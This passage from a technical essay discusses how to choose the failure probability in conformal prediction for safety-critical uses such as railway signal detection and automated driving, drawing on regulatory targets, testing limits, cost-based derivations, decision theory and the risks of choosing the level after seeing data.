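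GAME is a French abbreviation for "globally at least equivalent". EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note by the French railway safety authority, calls this the fundamental principle of railway safety: a new or modified system must not make the railway as a whole less safe. The EU regulation permits a target looser than 10⁻⁹ if the applicant shows that the railway will stay as safe as it is now. To make this comparison for a system that reads signals in place of a driver, an applicant needs to know how often drivers misread signals.

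Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children aged about 5 to 15. The railway standards put this rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year and allow a new technical system to add at most a twentieth of it, or 10⁻⁵ per person per year. For someone who spends 500 hours a year on trains, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of travel. Twenty functions that each failed at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would use up the allowance if every failure killed that passenger.

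The aviation limit is based on past accident rates. According to EASA's guidance, airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per hour. The guidance then assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gives each one a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Lindemann and colleagues likewise divide δ equally among the steps of a mission, but they chose their δ of 5% rather than deriving it from accident records.

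The EU railway rules give an applicant three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following accepted codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. EPSF expects the third to become more common, because new technologies often have no accepted code and no similar system to compare with. The European Commission requires that minor changes in the assumptions behind such an estimate do not lead to significantly different requirements. A calculation that treats successive misses as independent would probably not meet this condition, since the result in the earlier example changed by a factor of billions once misses came in runs. Pasche and colleagues' extrapolation beyond the largest recorded error would probably not meet it either when data are scarce.

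### Reading railway signals with δ = 0.1

On many secondary French lines, drivers still have to read signals beside the track. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) studies a camera system that could help by locating these signals. The researchers, some of whom worked at the national railway company SNCF, labelled every visible signal in 3,414 images from videos of 41 journeys, filmed from the front of the train. Their detectors draw a box around each signal, and calibration sets how much to enlarge the boxes so that they contain the whole signal. The researchers chose δ = 0.1 throughout and gave no reason for that value.

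The simplest version of the guarantee covers only signals the detector has found, because the system can enlarge a box that is slightly off but has no box to enlarge when the detector overlooks a signal. With 1,914 calibration images, one detector needed boxes about one and a half times as wide and high to meet the 10% limit, and signals it never found did not count as misses.

Andéol and colleagues also calibrated on whole images, where overlooked signals count as misses. Without further training on railway images, two of the three detectors could not meet a 10% limit with boxes of any size, because in too many images they found no signal at all. After further training, both could meet it with finite boxes. Even the strictest criterion required the boxes to contain only three quarters of the signals in an image, yet to satisfy it one of these detectors needed boxes more than 20 times as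 wide and high as the originals, which are too large to locate anything.

Suppose a train meets one stop signal an hour and runs past every one that the system misses. With a miss rate of 10%, it would pass a stop signal about once every ten hours. If one in 500 of these events caused an accident, as in Short's figures, the train would have an accident every 5,000 hours. The EU target for failures that could kill many people is 10⁻⁹ an hour, a hundred million times lower than the rate at which this train passes stop signals. A real train would do much better, because the camera sees each signal in many images and the driver is still watching. But those safeguards would have to provide nearly all of that hundred-million-fold reduction.

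If the 1,914 calibration images are exchangeable, the smallest usable δ is about 0.05%, which is stricter than the level chosen. But images from the same journey share a line, a camera and often the weather. If the guarantee has to hold for a new line, each journey counts as one case, and even with all 41 journeys the smallest usable δ would be 1/42, or about 2.4%.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover overlooked objects, box positions and labels together. The paper tested it on everyday photographs, with 2,500 images for calibration. The overall levels of 10% and 20% limited errors in positions and labels combined. The 10% was the sum of 5% for positions and 5% for labels, with a separate limit of 2% for overlooked objects. Stricter levels led to longer lists of labels. With one way of matching predictions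 to real objects, halving the overall level from 20% to 10% increased the average list from 0.9 to 8.7 labels. *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection* (Andéol and Masséna, 2025) then applied the framework to railway signals.

Andéol and colleagues write that conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach low enough risk levels, and call for larger data sets, better detectors and work with railway experts. Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues had similarly found in *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (2022) that machine learning was far from the required safety in one railway and one automotive example. They discuss ways to reduce errors, including combining different models, letting a model return no answer, and checking successive images against each other. Combining models and checking successive images work best when errors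 are independent.

### What regulators ask of learned components

EPSF goes further than the railway standards in asking for numbers. For a model that supplies safety data without a human check, EPSF wants a maximum probability for each wrong output that could lead to a hazard, valid within a defined scope of use, such as a range of speeds, light and weather. This is close to asking for a separate δ for each dangerous error. EPSF describes its note as an initial collection of thoughts and says it has no expertise in machine learning.

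An example in the note shows why the errors need separate limits. A camera system reports one of six things ahead of a train: nothing, a person, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train brakes hard for a person, animal, tree or rock. For smoke it speeds up to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stopped train. Mistaking a person for a tree therefore doesn't change what the train does, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. Of the 30 possible confusions, 12 are between things that make the train brake. An overall accuracy, or a single δ for all six labels, would count these the same as the potentially fatal ones.

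EPSF authorises only whole vehicles or fixed installations, so the applicant must show how a learned component's errors affect the rest of the train. The model must stop learning before it enters service, and the train must record the model's inputs so that investigators can replay an incident. The operator must check that accuracy does not decline as cameras age or signals change. EPSF considers some of its requirements achievable already and thinks others probably need more research.

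Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF explain in their 2024 conference paper, *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, that a formal proof of a model's accuracy seems out of reach for now. They therefore assume that the safety case will be partly statistical, and ask how many tests would be enough.

In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, and focus on how developers manage data, train models and verify the results. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers harm from an AI component's errors as well as from hardware faults. It sets no general miss rate. Developers derive the component's requirements from the safety of the whole vehicle under this standard.

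Rules for automated driving sometimes state a target for the whole vehicle. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, based on current accident data, and allows manufacturers to justify another measure. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. To derive δ from either target, a developer would have to estimate the probability of each step from a miss to a death.

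### Can testing show a very low failure rate?

Boucault and colleagues' question is easy to answer for a system that never fails during the test. If failures occur independently at a rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ an hour therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand trains running day and night would need about 340 years. Conformal prediction does not avoid this problem, because calibration is a form of testing. The same factor of three appeared in the guarantee for one calibration set.

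Butler and Finelli drew this conclusion for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying the rates requires that the programs fail independently, and showing independence at such low rates takes as much testing as showing the low rate itself.

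*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian statistics to calculate the chance that a system will keep running without failure after a failure-free test. If an engineer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, and the system then runs for T hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. An engineer who wants high confidence in a much longer period therefore needs strong evidence from outside the test.

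Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Driving in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

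One reply is that the learned component does not have to meet the whole target alone. If an independent safeguard catches all but one in 10,000 dangerous errors, a target of 10⁻⁹ an hour for the train leaves 10⁻⁵ for the component. Demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous error, or about four months for a hundred trains running continuously. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes such a safeguard. A neural network proposes where the track runs, and a conventional program checks the proposal against physical and geometric constraints. The program was developed with mathematical proof, so engineers don't have to establish the correctness of its logic by testing. But a wrong proposal that meets the constraints would pass the check, and engineers can only learn from data how often the network makes one. Butler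 and Finelli's objection also applies to the factor of 10,000.

A tester can also count events that are more common than deaths, such as injuries, hard braking or misses. This gives useful results much sooner, but the tester then needs the ratio of those events to deaths, and the ratio for human drivers may not apply to a machine that makes different mistakes. Another way to speed up testing is to simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster with this method. The accuracy of the results depends on how well the simulator reproduces the causes and frequency of dangerous situations.

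Large fleets have made some of the required distances achievable. By July 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 100 million miles without a human at the wheel, more than a third of Kalra and Paddock's figure. That distance helps in checking a rate of about one death per 100 million miles, but a target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour is much harder to check. It requires three billion hours of driving, which is 75 billion miles at 25 miles an hour.

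Railway signalling shows how hard it is to confirm such a target even after decades in service. Short estimated that train control units and four types of signalling system had run for 710 million equipment-hours without causing a known accident. Counting one accident instead of none, to be cautious, gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. Short assumed 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, which puts the rate of unsafe failures between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ an hour. That is the SIL 2 band, although all the equipment was SIL 4. Including guesses for equipment without published figures lowered the estimate to about 10⁻⁸, the edge of SIL 4. Even the first estimate is not very cautious, because counting one accident gives only 63% confidence. For 95% confidence, all these rates would be three times higher.

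Regulators accepted that equipment without statistical proof of its failure rate, but whether a neural network needs such proof depends on what else engineers can check. In conventional signalling software, people write the rules, and other people can examine whether the rules are complete and the code follows them. EPSF points out that such an examination is not enough for a learned model, because training sets the parameters that determine its output. Until engineers have an equally trusted way to examine those parameters, a learned model's safety case has to rely more on test results. Those results also stop applying sooner, because retraining produces a new model. Hours driven with the old model count towards the new one only if the developer can show that the two fail in the same way.

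## Can the level be derived from the costs of errors, and who should decide?

In published work, δ is usually 5% or 10%, as in the earlier pedestrian and railway examples. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, study how to act on a region when errors have serious consequences, but they also take a small level, "such as 0.05", as given. The use of 5% probably comes from significance testing, where the statistician R. A. Fisher called it a convenient limit in 1925.

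The choice of failure probability δ can affect a paper's conclusions. In *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine methods that make an image classifier forget some of its training data. The usual test counts an image as forgotten when the model mislabels it. They object that the true label often stays in the model's prediction region. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 calibration images, this happened for more than half of the mislabelled images. They give no reason when they introduce this value of δ, though they try others later. A smaller δ makes the prediction regions larger, so more of them contain the true label and the model seems to have forgotten less.

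A shared convention for δ makes sense when researchers compare algorithms, because region sizes are comparable only at the same δ and a miss in a benchmark hurts nobody. A deployed system needs a level that reflects the consequences of its misses.

### Putting a price on a miss

Suppose each metre of radius costs a, because the car has to slow down or take a longer route, and each miss costs b on average. If the forecast errors have an exponential tail of scale s, the radius is s·ln(1/δ), and the expected cost of one forecast is

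a·s·ln(1/δ) + b·δ.

A smaller δ raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative, −a·s/δ + b, equal to zero gives the cheapest level:

δ = a·s/b.

With a = 1 per metre, s = 0.3 m and b = 1,000, the best δ is 0.0003 and the radius is 2.43 m. The expected cost is 2.73 per forecast, including 0.30 from misses. At δ = 0.05 the radius would be only 0.90 m, but the expected cost would be 50.9, nearly all of it from misses.

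The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how bad a chosen failure probability assumes a miss to be. With these errors, a designer who picks a 5% failure probability is treating a miss as no worse than six metres of extra radius, and one who picks 10% is treating it as no worse than three. Few designers would defend either judgement for a car near pedestrians, although they might for a slow robot with a soft bumper.

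The hard part is estimating b, which averages over harmless and fatal misses. If one miss in 10,000 injures somebody and an injury costs 10 million, b is 1,000. Estimates of the dangerous share of misses can easily be wrong by a factor of ten (see the previous section), which makes b wrong by the same factor. The table shows how the answer changes with b and with the tail. Both power-law tails have the same 5% radius as the exponential one, 0.90 m.

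| Tail of the errors | Cost of a miss, b | Cheapest δ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 0.003 | 1.74 m |
| Exponential | 1,000 | 0.0003 | 2.43 m |
| Exponential | 10,000 | 0.00003 | 3.12 m |
| Power law, ξ = 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.0007 | 2.65 m |
| Power law, ξ = 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 4.32 m |

With an exponential tail, a tenfold error in b changes the optimal δ tenfold but moves the radius by only 0.69 m. With a heavier tail, the optimal δ is larger, because each further cut in δ adds more metres to the radius and so stops being worthwhile sooner. Even at this larger δ, the circle is larger than with the exponential tail.

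Guessing b too low is worse than guessing it too high. If b is really 1,000, assuming 100 raises the expected cost from 2.73 to 4.74, while assuming 10,000 raises it only to 3.15. A designer who considers 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely should use their average, 3,700, because the expected cost depends on b only through its average. The level is then 0.00008, almost four times stricter than the level for 1,000.

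The same calculation shows the value of more calibration data. A δ of 0.0003 requires at least 3,333 calibration walks. With 19 walks, the lowest δ a team can use is 5%, and the cost is 50.9 per forecast. With 99 walks it could use 1%, which reduces the cost to 11.4. With 999 walks it could use 0.1%, and the cost would be 3.1, close to the minimum.

A constant cost per metre is a simplification. The delivery robot described earlier could pass between two people as long as C was at most 1.4 m, so for that robot the cost jumps when C exceeds 1.4 m and hardly changes otherwise. The formula also needs a finite b. If a designer treats the cost of an injury as infinite, δ becomes zero, the circle becomes infinite and the car never moves.

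### A guaranteed floor

A region's size matters only because of what a doctor or a planner does with the region. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, therefore start from the action. They score every combination of action and true outcome with a utility, a number that is higher for better results. For each case x, a policy chooses an action a(x) and promises a floor ν(x) below which the utility should not fall. They look for the policy with the highest average floor, on the condition that

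P(utility of a(X) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − δ.

In finance, such a floor is called value at risk. It suits a decision maker who wants results that are good enough nearly all the time and will accept a lower average in exchange.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that prediction regions are the right summary for this decision maker. If the decision maker knows only the region, and δ is below one half, the best policy against the least favourable distribution is to take the action with the best worst-case result within the region. Even someone who knew the full probabilities could do no better than to build a suitable region and apply this "max-min" rule to it.

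Their method, Risk-Averse Calibration, constructs such regions in three steps:

1. For each case, use the model's probabilities to work out the highest floor that each possible level of coverage would allow.
2. Give more coverage to cases where it lowers the floor only a little, and less to cases where it lowers the floor a lot. A single number controls this trade-off.
3. Use the calibration set to choose that number so that overall coverage is at least 1 − δ.

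The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, although the floors are then lower than they could be. It is still a marginal guarantee, and the second step spreads coverage unevenly by design, so a patient for whom caution has serious drawbacks may get much less than the stated coverage.

The main experiment in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* uses chest X-rays from four groups of patients. A neural network estimates the probability of each condition, and the policy picks one of four actions. The researchers drew up the following utilities with help from an AI system.

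| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the region contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the lowest utility is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics or quarantine, and 4 for more tests. The max-min rule therefore selects more tests, which give a utility of at least 4 if either label is correct.

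The researchers compared this with a policy that takes the action with the highest expected utility, using the model's calibrated probabilities. That policy had the best average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. With δ = 0.02, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this share to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a second experiment, on film recommendations with δ = 0.05, Risk-Averse Calibration recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and average utility fell by 15%.

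The 60% is partly a result of the utilities. For a patient who is either healthy or has COVID-19, taking no action has the highest expected utility under the table's values unless the probability of COVID-19 exceeds 43%. If leaving a COVID-19 patient untreated is as serious as the researchers' term "critical mistake" suggests, the table understates the harm. A small δ then compensates for a problem that more realistic utilities would have avoided.

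### Losses outside the region

A floor that holds 98% of the time places no limit on how bad the other 2% can be. Wang and Dobriban address this by minimizing the expected loss, which includes the losses from misses. For an action a, let ℓ_in be the largest loss for any outcome in the region and ℓ_out the largest loss for any outcome outside it. If all the decision maker knows is that the region contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest possible expected loss is

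ℓ_in + δ·max(ℓ_out − ℓ_in, 0).

This worst case puts probability 1 − δ on the most harmful outcome inside the region and δ on the most harmful one outside it, if that one is worse. The best policy takes the action that minimizes expected harm in this worst case. When δ = 0, this policy is the max-min rule.

They repeated the X-ray experiment with two sets of losses. The first came from subtracting each utility in the table above from 10. The second multiplied the losses for most wrong treatments of sick patients by ten, so that taking no action for a COVID-19 patient had a loss of 100 instead of 10. When the region contains only "COVID-19", the max-min rule always chooses quarantine, which has no loss if the region is right. Under the second set, quarantining a patient who has pneumonia has a loss of 70, so the worst-case expected loss is 70δ for quarantine, compared with 2 + 4δ for ordering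 more tests. Wang and Dobriban's rule therefore switches to more tests once δ exceeds 3%. Under the original losses, it would switch only above 50%.

The results, averaged over 20 random splits of the data, fit this calculation. With the original losses, their full method, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction, did about as well as Risk-Averse Calibration on worst-case loss, with slightly higher average loss but fewer critical mistakes. With the harsher losses, Risk-Averse Calibration deteriorated sharply as δ grew, while Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes.

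Wang and Dobriban ran a similar test on photographs from a driving data set. A detector estimated whether something was close ahead, to the left or to the right, and the policy chose a manoeuvre. The average loss of Risk-Averse Calibration began to rise at a δ of about 3%, but the new method's did not. They call this a toy experiment. It involved no moving car, and they chose the loss for a collision themselves.

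Neither method derives δ. Kiyani and colleagues say theirs meets "user-defined risk thresholds", and their algorithm takes the level as its first input. Wang and Dobriban's theory comes closer to deriving a level. When the true probabilities are known, δ is only an upper limit on the failure probability, so the best regions have coverage above 1 − δ if the losses favour it. Removing the limit would let the losses alone set the level, but Wang and Dobriban keep it. Their derivation also assumes that coverage holds for every type of case. No method can guarantee this from limited data without further assumptions, so in practice they use ordinary marginal regions and rely on experiments to show that the rule still helps.

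Still, including the losses outside the region makes a poorly chosen δ less harmful. For a designer who can't estimate b to within a factor of ten, this may be more useful than a formula for the best level.

### Is coverage the right target?

Both methods assume that the action does not change the outcome. This is reasonable for a diagnosis but doubtful for a pedestrian who reacts to the car. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) points out that when the outcome depends on the action, the uncertainty cannot be specified separately from the decision rule, and it develops a theory for such cases.

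The computer scientist Ben Recht criticised coverage more broadly in a series of blog posts. Jessica Hullman summarises his objections in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* He argues that a marginal guarantee is often of little use because a decision maker wants to know about the case at hand, and that acting on predictions can change the conditions under which the guarantee was valid. He also argues that researchers care too much about having a guarantee and too little about whether the intervals are narrow enough to use. Recht notes that 95% coverage is possible with only two data points. With split conformal prediction, the region would then be infinite.

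Recht's last objection concerns recourse, the chance to correct a bad decision later. A doctor who prescribes the wrong cream can try another one next week. For Recht, the main question is whether the decision maker can still act after a prediction turns out to be wrong. Where that is possible, Recht argues, single best guesses followed by corrections lead to nearly optimal decisions.

The cost formula shows when Recht's recommendation to use the forecast alone is right. Recourse lowers b, the cost of a miss. In the pedestrian example, a·s is 0.3, so if b is 0.3 or less, the cost is lowest at δ = 1. The best circle then has a radius of zero, and the planner should use only the forecast position. A car that has hit someone has no such recourse, and b is large.

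Hullman accepts most of the objections but not the conclusion. Whether a region helps depends on the decision, how the region was built and what people would use instead. A hurried doctor who sees several possible diagnoses may consider one that a single best guess would have left out. Commenting on the post, the statistician Andrew Gelman added that uncertainty matters much more for one big decision than for a series of small ones that people can adjust. Another reader pointed out that after a wrong diagnosis, the remaining treatments are usually worse than those available at the start.

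In *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, John Cherian responds to another part of the critique, that the guarantee averages over calibration sets. Cherian compares split conformal prediction with taking the (1 − δ)-quantile of the calibration errors. The conformal correction to this quantile changes average coverage by far less than coverage varies between calibration sets. Cherian concludes that for large n the exact guarantee matters little, and that the real benefits come from holding out data and choosing a good score.

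Cherian adds that the correction is most useful for extreme quantiles and small calibration sets, conditions that tend to arise with a cost-based level. With 1,000 walks and δ = 0.0003, the plain quantile is the largest error. Its average miss rate is 1 in 1,001, more than three times the target, and the designer gets no warning. The conformal rule returns an infinite circle, which at least shows that the data are insufficient. This does not answer Recht's point about decisions. Coverage is a reasonable target for a planner that must avoid people without human help, as long as misses are serious and irreversible. The case for coverage is weaker when a person reads the region and decides what to do.

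### What people do with prediction regions

*Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) explains that the lists appeal to doctors because they resemble the differential diagnoses doctors already write and help rule serious conditions in or out. It also warns that some medical papers wrongly treat the coverage level as a statement about the individual patient.

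Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it is still hard to say how useful prediction sets are to people, because it is unclear how coverage relates to the decision maker's goals and strategies. A stricter δ changes nothing for a doctor who reads only the first diagnosis on a list, but it could lead to many unnecessary treatments if the doctor treats for the most dangerous disease listed. The best level for one doctor may therefore be bad for another, even with the same patients and the same costs of errors.

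Hullman's group tested how accurately people labelled photographs with and without help from a neural network. According to a later post by Hullman, some participants had no help, while others saw the model's top guess with its probability, its top ten guesses with their probabilities, or a conformal list with δ = 0.05. On ordinary photographs, the conformal lists had little advantage over the other two displays, and for some types of image they lowered accuracy. The lists contained about 11 labels on average for easy images and 30 for hard ones.

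On photographs altered to differ from the training data, people were slightly more accurate with the conformal lists, even though these averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones, with some longer than 100. The conformal lists included the true label for 95% of the altered test images, compared with 83% for the top ten guesses and 70% for the top guess alone. The advantage may therefore come from higher coverage and not from the conformal method. The experiment also gives little evidence about what happens when the stated 95% is false, because coverage stayed at that level.

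In a preregistered randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues (2024), people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage guarantee, according to a summary in the comments on Hullman's first post. Conformal lists are short when the model is confident and long when it is not, so people can judge from the length how far to trust the model.

Hullman's experiment used a single level, so it can't show which δ helps people most. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2023) addressed that question in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*. In their system, the expert must choose a label from the list, and the designer searches for the level at which the expert is expected to be right most often. This derives δ from a goal, but one in which every mistake counts the same.

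### Who pays for a miss

The cost formula adds up costs without regard to who bears them. In the pedestrian example, a larger circle slows journeys for passengers and the operator, while the pedestrian suffers most of the harm from a miss. Suppose the company would have to pay for only a tenth of that harm. If it correctly minimizes its own costs, it will use b = 100 instead of 1,000 and get δ = 0.003, ten times the level that minimizes everyone's combined costs.

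Philosophers discuss such choices as problems of inductive risk. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. On this view, an engineer who sets δ makes a moral judgement, even if the value is a software default.

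Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever must act. This is useful because the same result may inform many decisions with different stakes. Applying this to prediction regions would mean publishing the radius at several levels, such as 1.21 m for 10% and 1.64 m for 5%. The makers of a delivery robot and of a lorry could then use the same forecaster at different levels.

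Jeffrey's division of labour relieves the engineer of one value judgement but leaves others. Rudner had already answered that stating a probability means accepting that the probability is correct. Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists disagreed about which tissue samples showed tumours, so there was a risk of error before anyone ran a statistical test. Engineers who calibrate a signal detector must similarly decide whether a box that cuts off the edge of a signal counts as a miss, and whether to leave out blurred images. Each choice changes C, whatever δ the user later picks.

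### A fixed convention or a justified level

Statisticians have argued over the same problem for the significance level α, the chance of reporting an effect when there is none. In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering the usual threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005, because results just below 0.05 are weak evidence. Lakens and colleagues replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) that a new default would be no better founded than the old one, and that researchers should choose and explain a level for each study before collecting data. Maier and Lakens (2022) described one way to choose it, by minimizing the combined rate of false positives and false negatives, weighted by how serious each is. The derivation of δ = a·s/b follows the same approach, with the radius in place of false negatives.

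One reason to prefer a fixed convention is that people who write their own justification can choose the assumptions that lead to the level they want. With b uncertain between 100 and 10,000, a company could defend any δ from 0.003 to 0.00003. A small team may also have no sound basis for estimating b, and a bad estimate can be worse than a default that others have used for years. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt argues in *Bias and Values in Scientific Research* (2009) that shared standards let researchers trust each other's results without first finding out how each author weighs different errors. A regulator can also check a fixed number much more easily than an argument.

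These reasons support a limit that the designer does not control, but not 5% in particular or the same limit for every system. A regulator could set the largest permitted δ, or the value of b, for a class of systems with similar hazards, much as safety standards set stricter limits for more severe accidents. Engineers would measure the tail of the errors and the effect of larger regions on the system. They could always choose a stricter level, and would have to explain in writing how they arrived at it. The people at risk would also have some influence through the regulator, which they do not have when the "user" who specifies the level is a member of the design team.

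A written justification should contain enough for an outsider to recompute the number:

- what counts as a miss, and whether the level applies to one forecast, one journey or some other unit;
- the estimated costs of a larger region and of a miss, with a range for each, where the estimates come from and who bears the costs;
- the levels that these ranges imply, and the reason for choosing one of them;
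- the size of the calibration set, and whether a lack of data forced a looser level than the costs alone would give;
- how the region's size and the number of blocked routes change at neighbouring levels, measured on data outside the calibration set;
- who approved the level and when, which should be before anyone saw the calibration scores.

In the entry on data, the team with 19 walks would have to state that the level derived from the error costs is 0.0003, but the lowest level its data can support is 0.05. The team should then say what it will do about the gap. It could keep the car at walking pace, where a miss does far less harm, until it has recorded the other 3,314 walks.

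## May the level be chosen after seeing the data?

The ordinary guarantee requires a designer to fix δ before looking at the calibration scores, but developers often compute regions at several levels and keep the one that looks usable. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, describe a two-label problem in which the analyst finds that most 95% regions contain both labels, and so tries 80%. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* compares this practice to p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until the result looks significant.

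### How the guarantee fails

Suppose many teams each record 19 independent walks and want a circle with a radius below 1.5 m, a distance that 10% of future forecast errors exceed. Each team first tries δ = 0.05, which makes the radius equal to its largest error. If that radius is below 1.5 m, the team reports a failure probability of 5%. Otherwise it switches to δ = 0.10, uses its second-largest error as the radius and reports 10%.

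A team reports 5% only if all 19 of its errors are below 1.5 m. As calculated earlier, this happens to 13.5% of teams, and all of them have true miss rates above 10%. Their average miss rate is 14.5%, almost three times the stated 5%. The circles looked usable because the 19 walks happened to include no large errors.

The teams that report 10% have an average miss rate of 8.6%. Over all teams, the average miss rate is 9.4% and the average stated level is 9.3%, so comparing these averages would hardly reveal the problem, which lies almost entirely with the teams that report the stricter level.

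### Choosing on one data set and calibrating on another

The simplest remedy is to choose δ on data that play no part in the calibration:

1. Train the forecaster, then divide the remaining cases at random into a selection set and a calibration set.
2. Compute the scores on the selection set, try as many levels as necessary, and settle on one δ.
3. Compute C from the calibration set at that δ, and keep the result.

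δ is now fixed independently of the calibration scores, so the proof from equally likely ranks applies again. But if the developer dislikes the final radius and returns to step 2, they need a fresh calibration set for the result to be valid.

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla mention a version of this method in which the developer builds the regions from the calibration set and measures their size on a third set. This version is not safe in general. If the score is distance, every circle has radius C whichever set the developer measures it on, so choosing the level by size still means choosing it by the calibration scores.

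Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for calibration. With 38 walks, the smallest δ with a finite region is 1/39, or 2.6%, but putting half of them in the selection set raises it to 5%. The final region may also differ in size from the one the developer liked. If errors are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.3 m and each set has 1,000 walks, the two radii at δ = 0.05 typically differ by about 6 cm.

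### Regions that hold at every level

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's method makes the guarantee hold for all levels at once, so it holds for whichever level the developer picks. The method does not require a selection set.

Let F(t) be the coverage of the region with threshold t, and let F̂(t) be the share of the n calibration scores that are at most t. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality states that for independent scores, with probability at least 1 − β,

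F(t) ≥ F̂(t) − √(ln(2/β)/(2n)) for every t.

For each δ, the method takes the smallest threshold at which the right-hand side is at least 1 − δ. When the inequality holds, every one of these regions has its stated coverage, so the developer can choose δ for any reason, including the size of the regions. The guarantee is calibration-conditional, with the usual exception probability β.

For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the subtracted margin is 4.3 percentage points. A region with a stated failure probability of 5% may therefore leave out only 7 of the 1,000 calibration scores (0.7%). The table compares this method with others at the same level. The radii are averages for exponentially distributed errors with a mean of 0.3 m.

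| How the developer sets δ = 0.05 | Scores left outside, of 1,000 | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, marginal guarantee | 49 | 0.90 m |
| Fixed in advance, guarantee for one set with β = 0.05 | 38 | 0.98 m |
| Chosen from five levels listed in advance, β = 0.05 | 34 | 1.01 m |
| Chosen freely, DKW band, β = 0.05 | 7 | 1.47 m |

Because of the margin, small levels require far more walks. With 1,000 walks, the DKW band gives no finite region at levels below 4.3%. Reaching 1% takes about 18,400 walks, compared with 299 for a level fixed in advance.

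The DKW margin has the same width everywhere, but the share of scores above a high threshold varies much less between samples than the share above the median, so the margin is far wider than necessary in the tail. According to Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's formula, the chance that the 5% region falls short is at most about four in a billion, even though β was set to one in twenty. They recommend a band by Dümbgen and Wellner for high coverage levels. Its width near the top of the distribution shrinks roughly like (ln ln n)/n, compared with 1/√n for DKW. At n = 10,000 these rates are about 0.0002 and 0.01, before constant factors. The developer has to find the constants for the narrower band by simulation.

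A short list of candidate levels is often enough, as the third row of the table shows. If the developer writes down five levels before seeing the data and gives each an exception probability of β/5, the union bound keeps the total exception probability at or below β, whichever level is chosen. The smallest calibration set that supports δ = 0.05 then grows from 59 cases to 90.

### E-values

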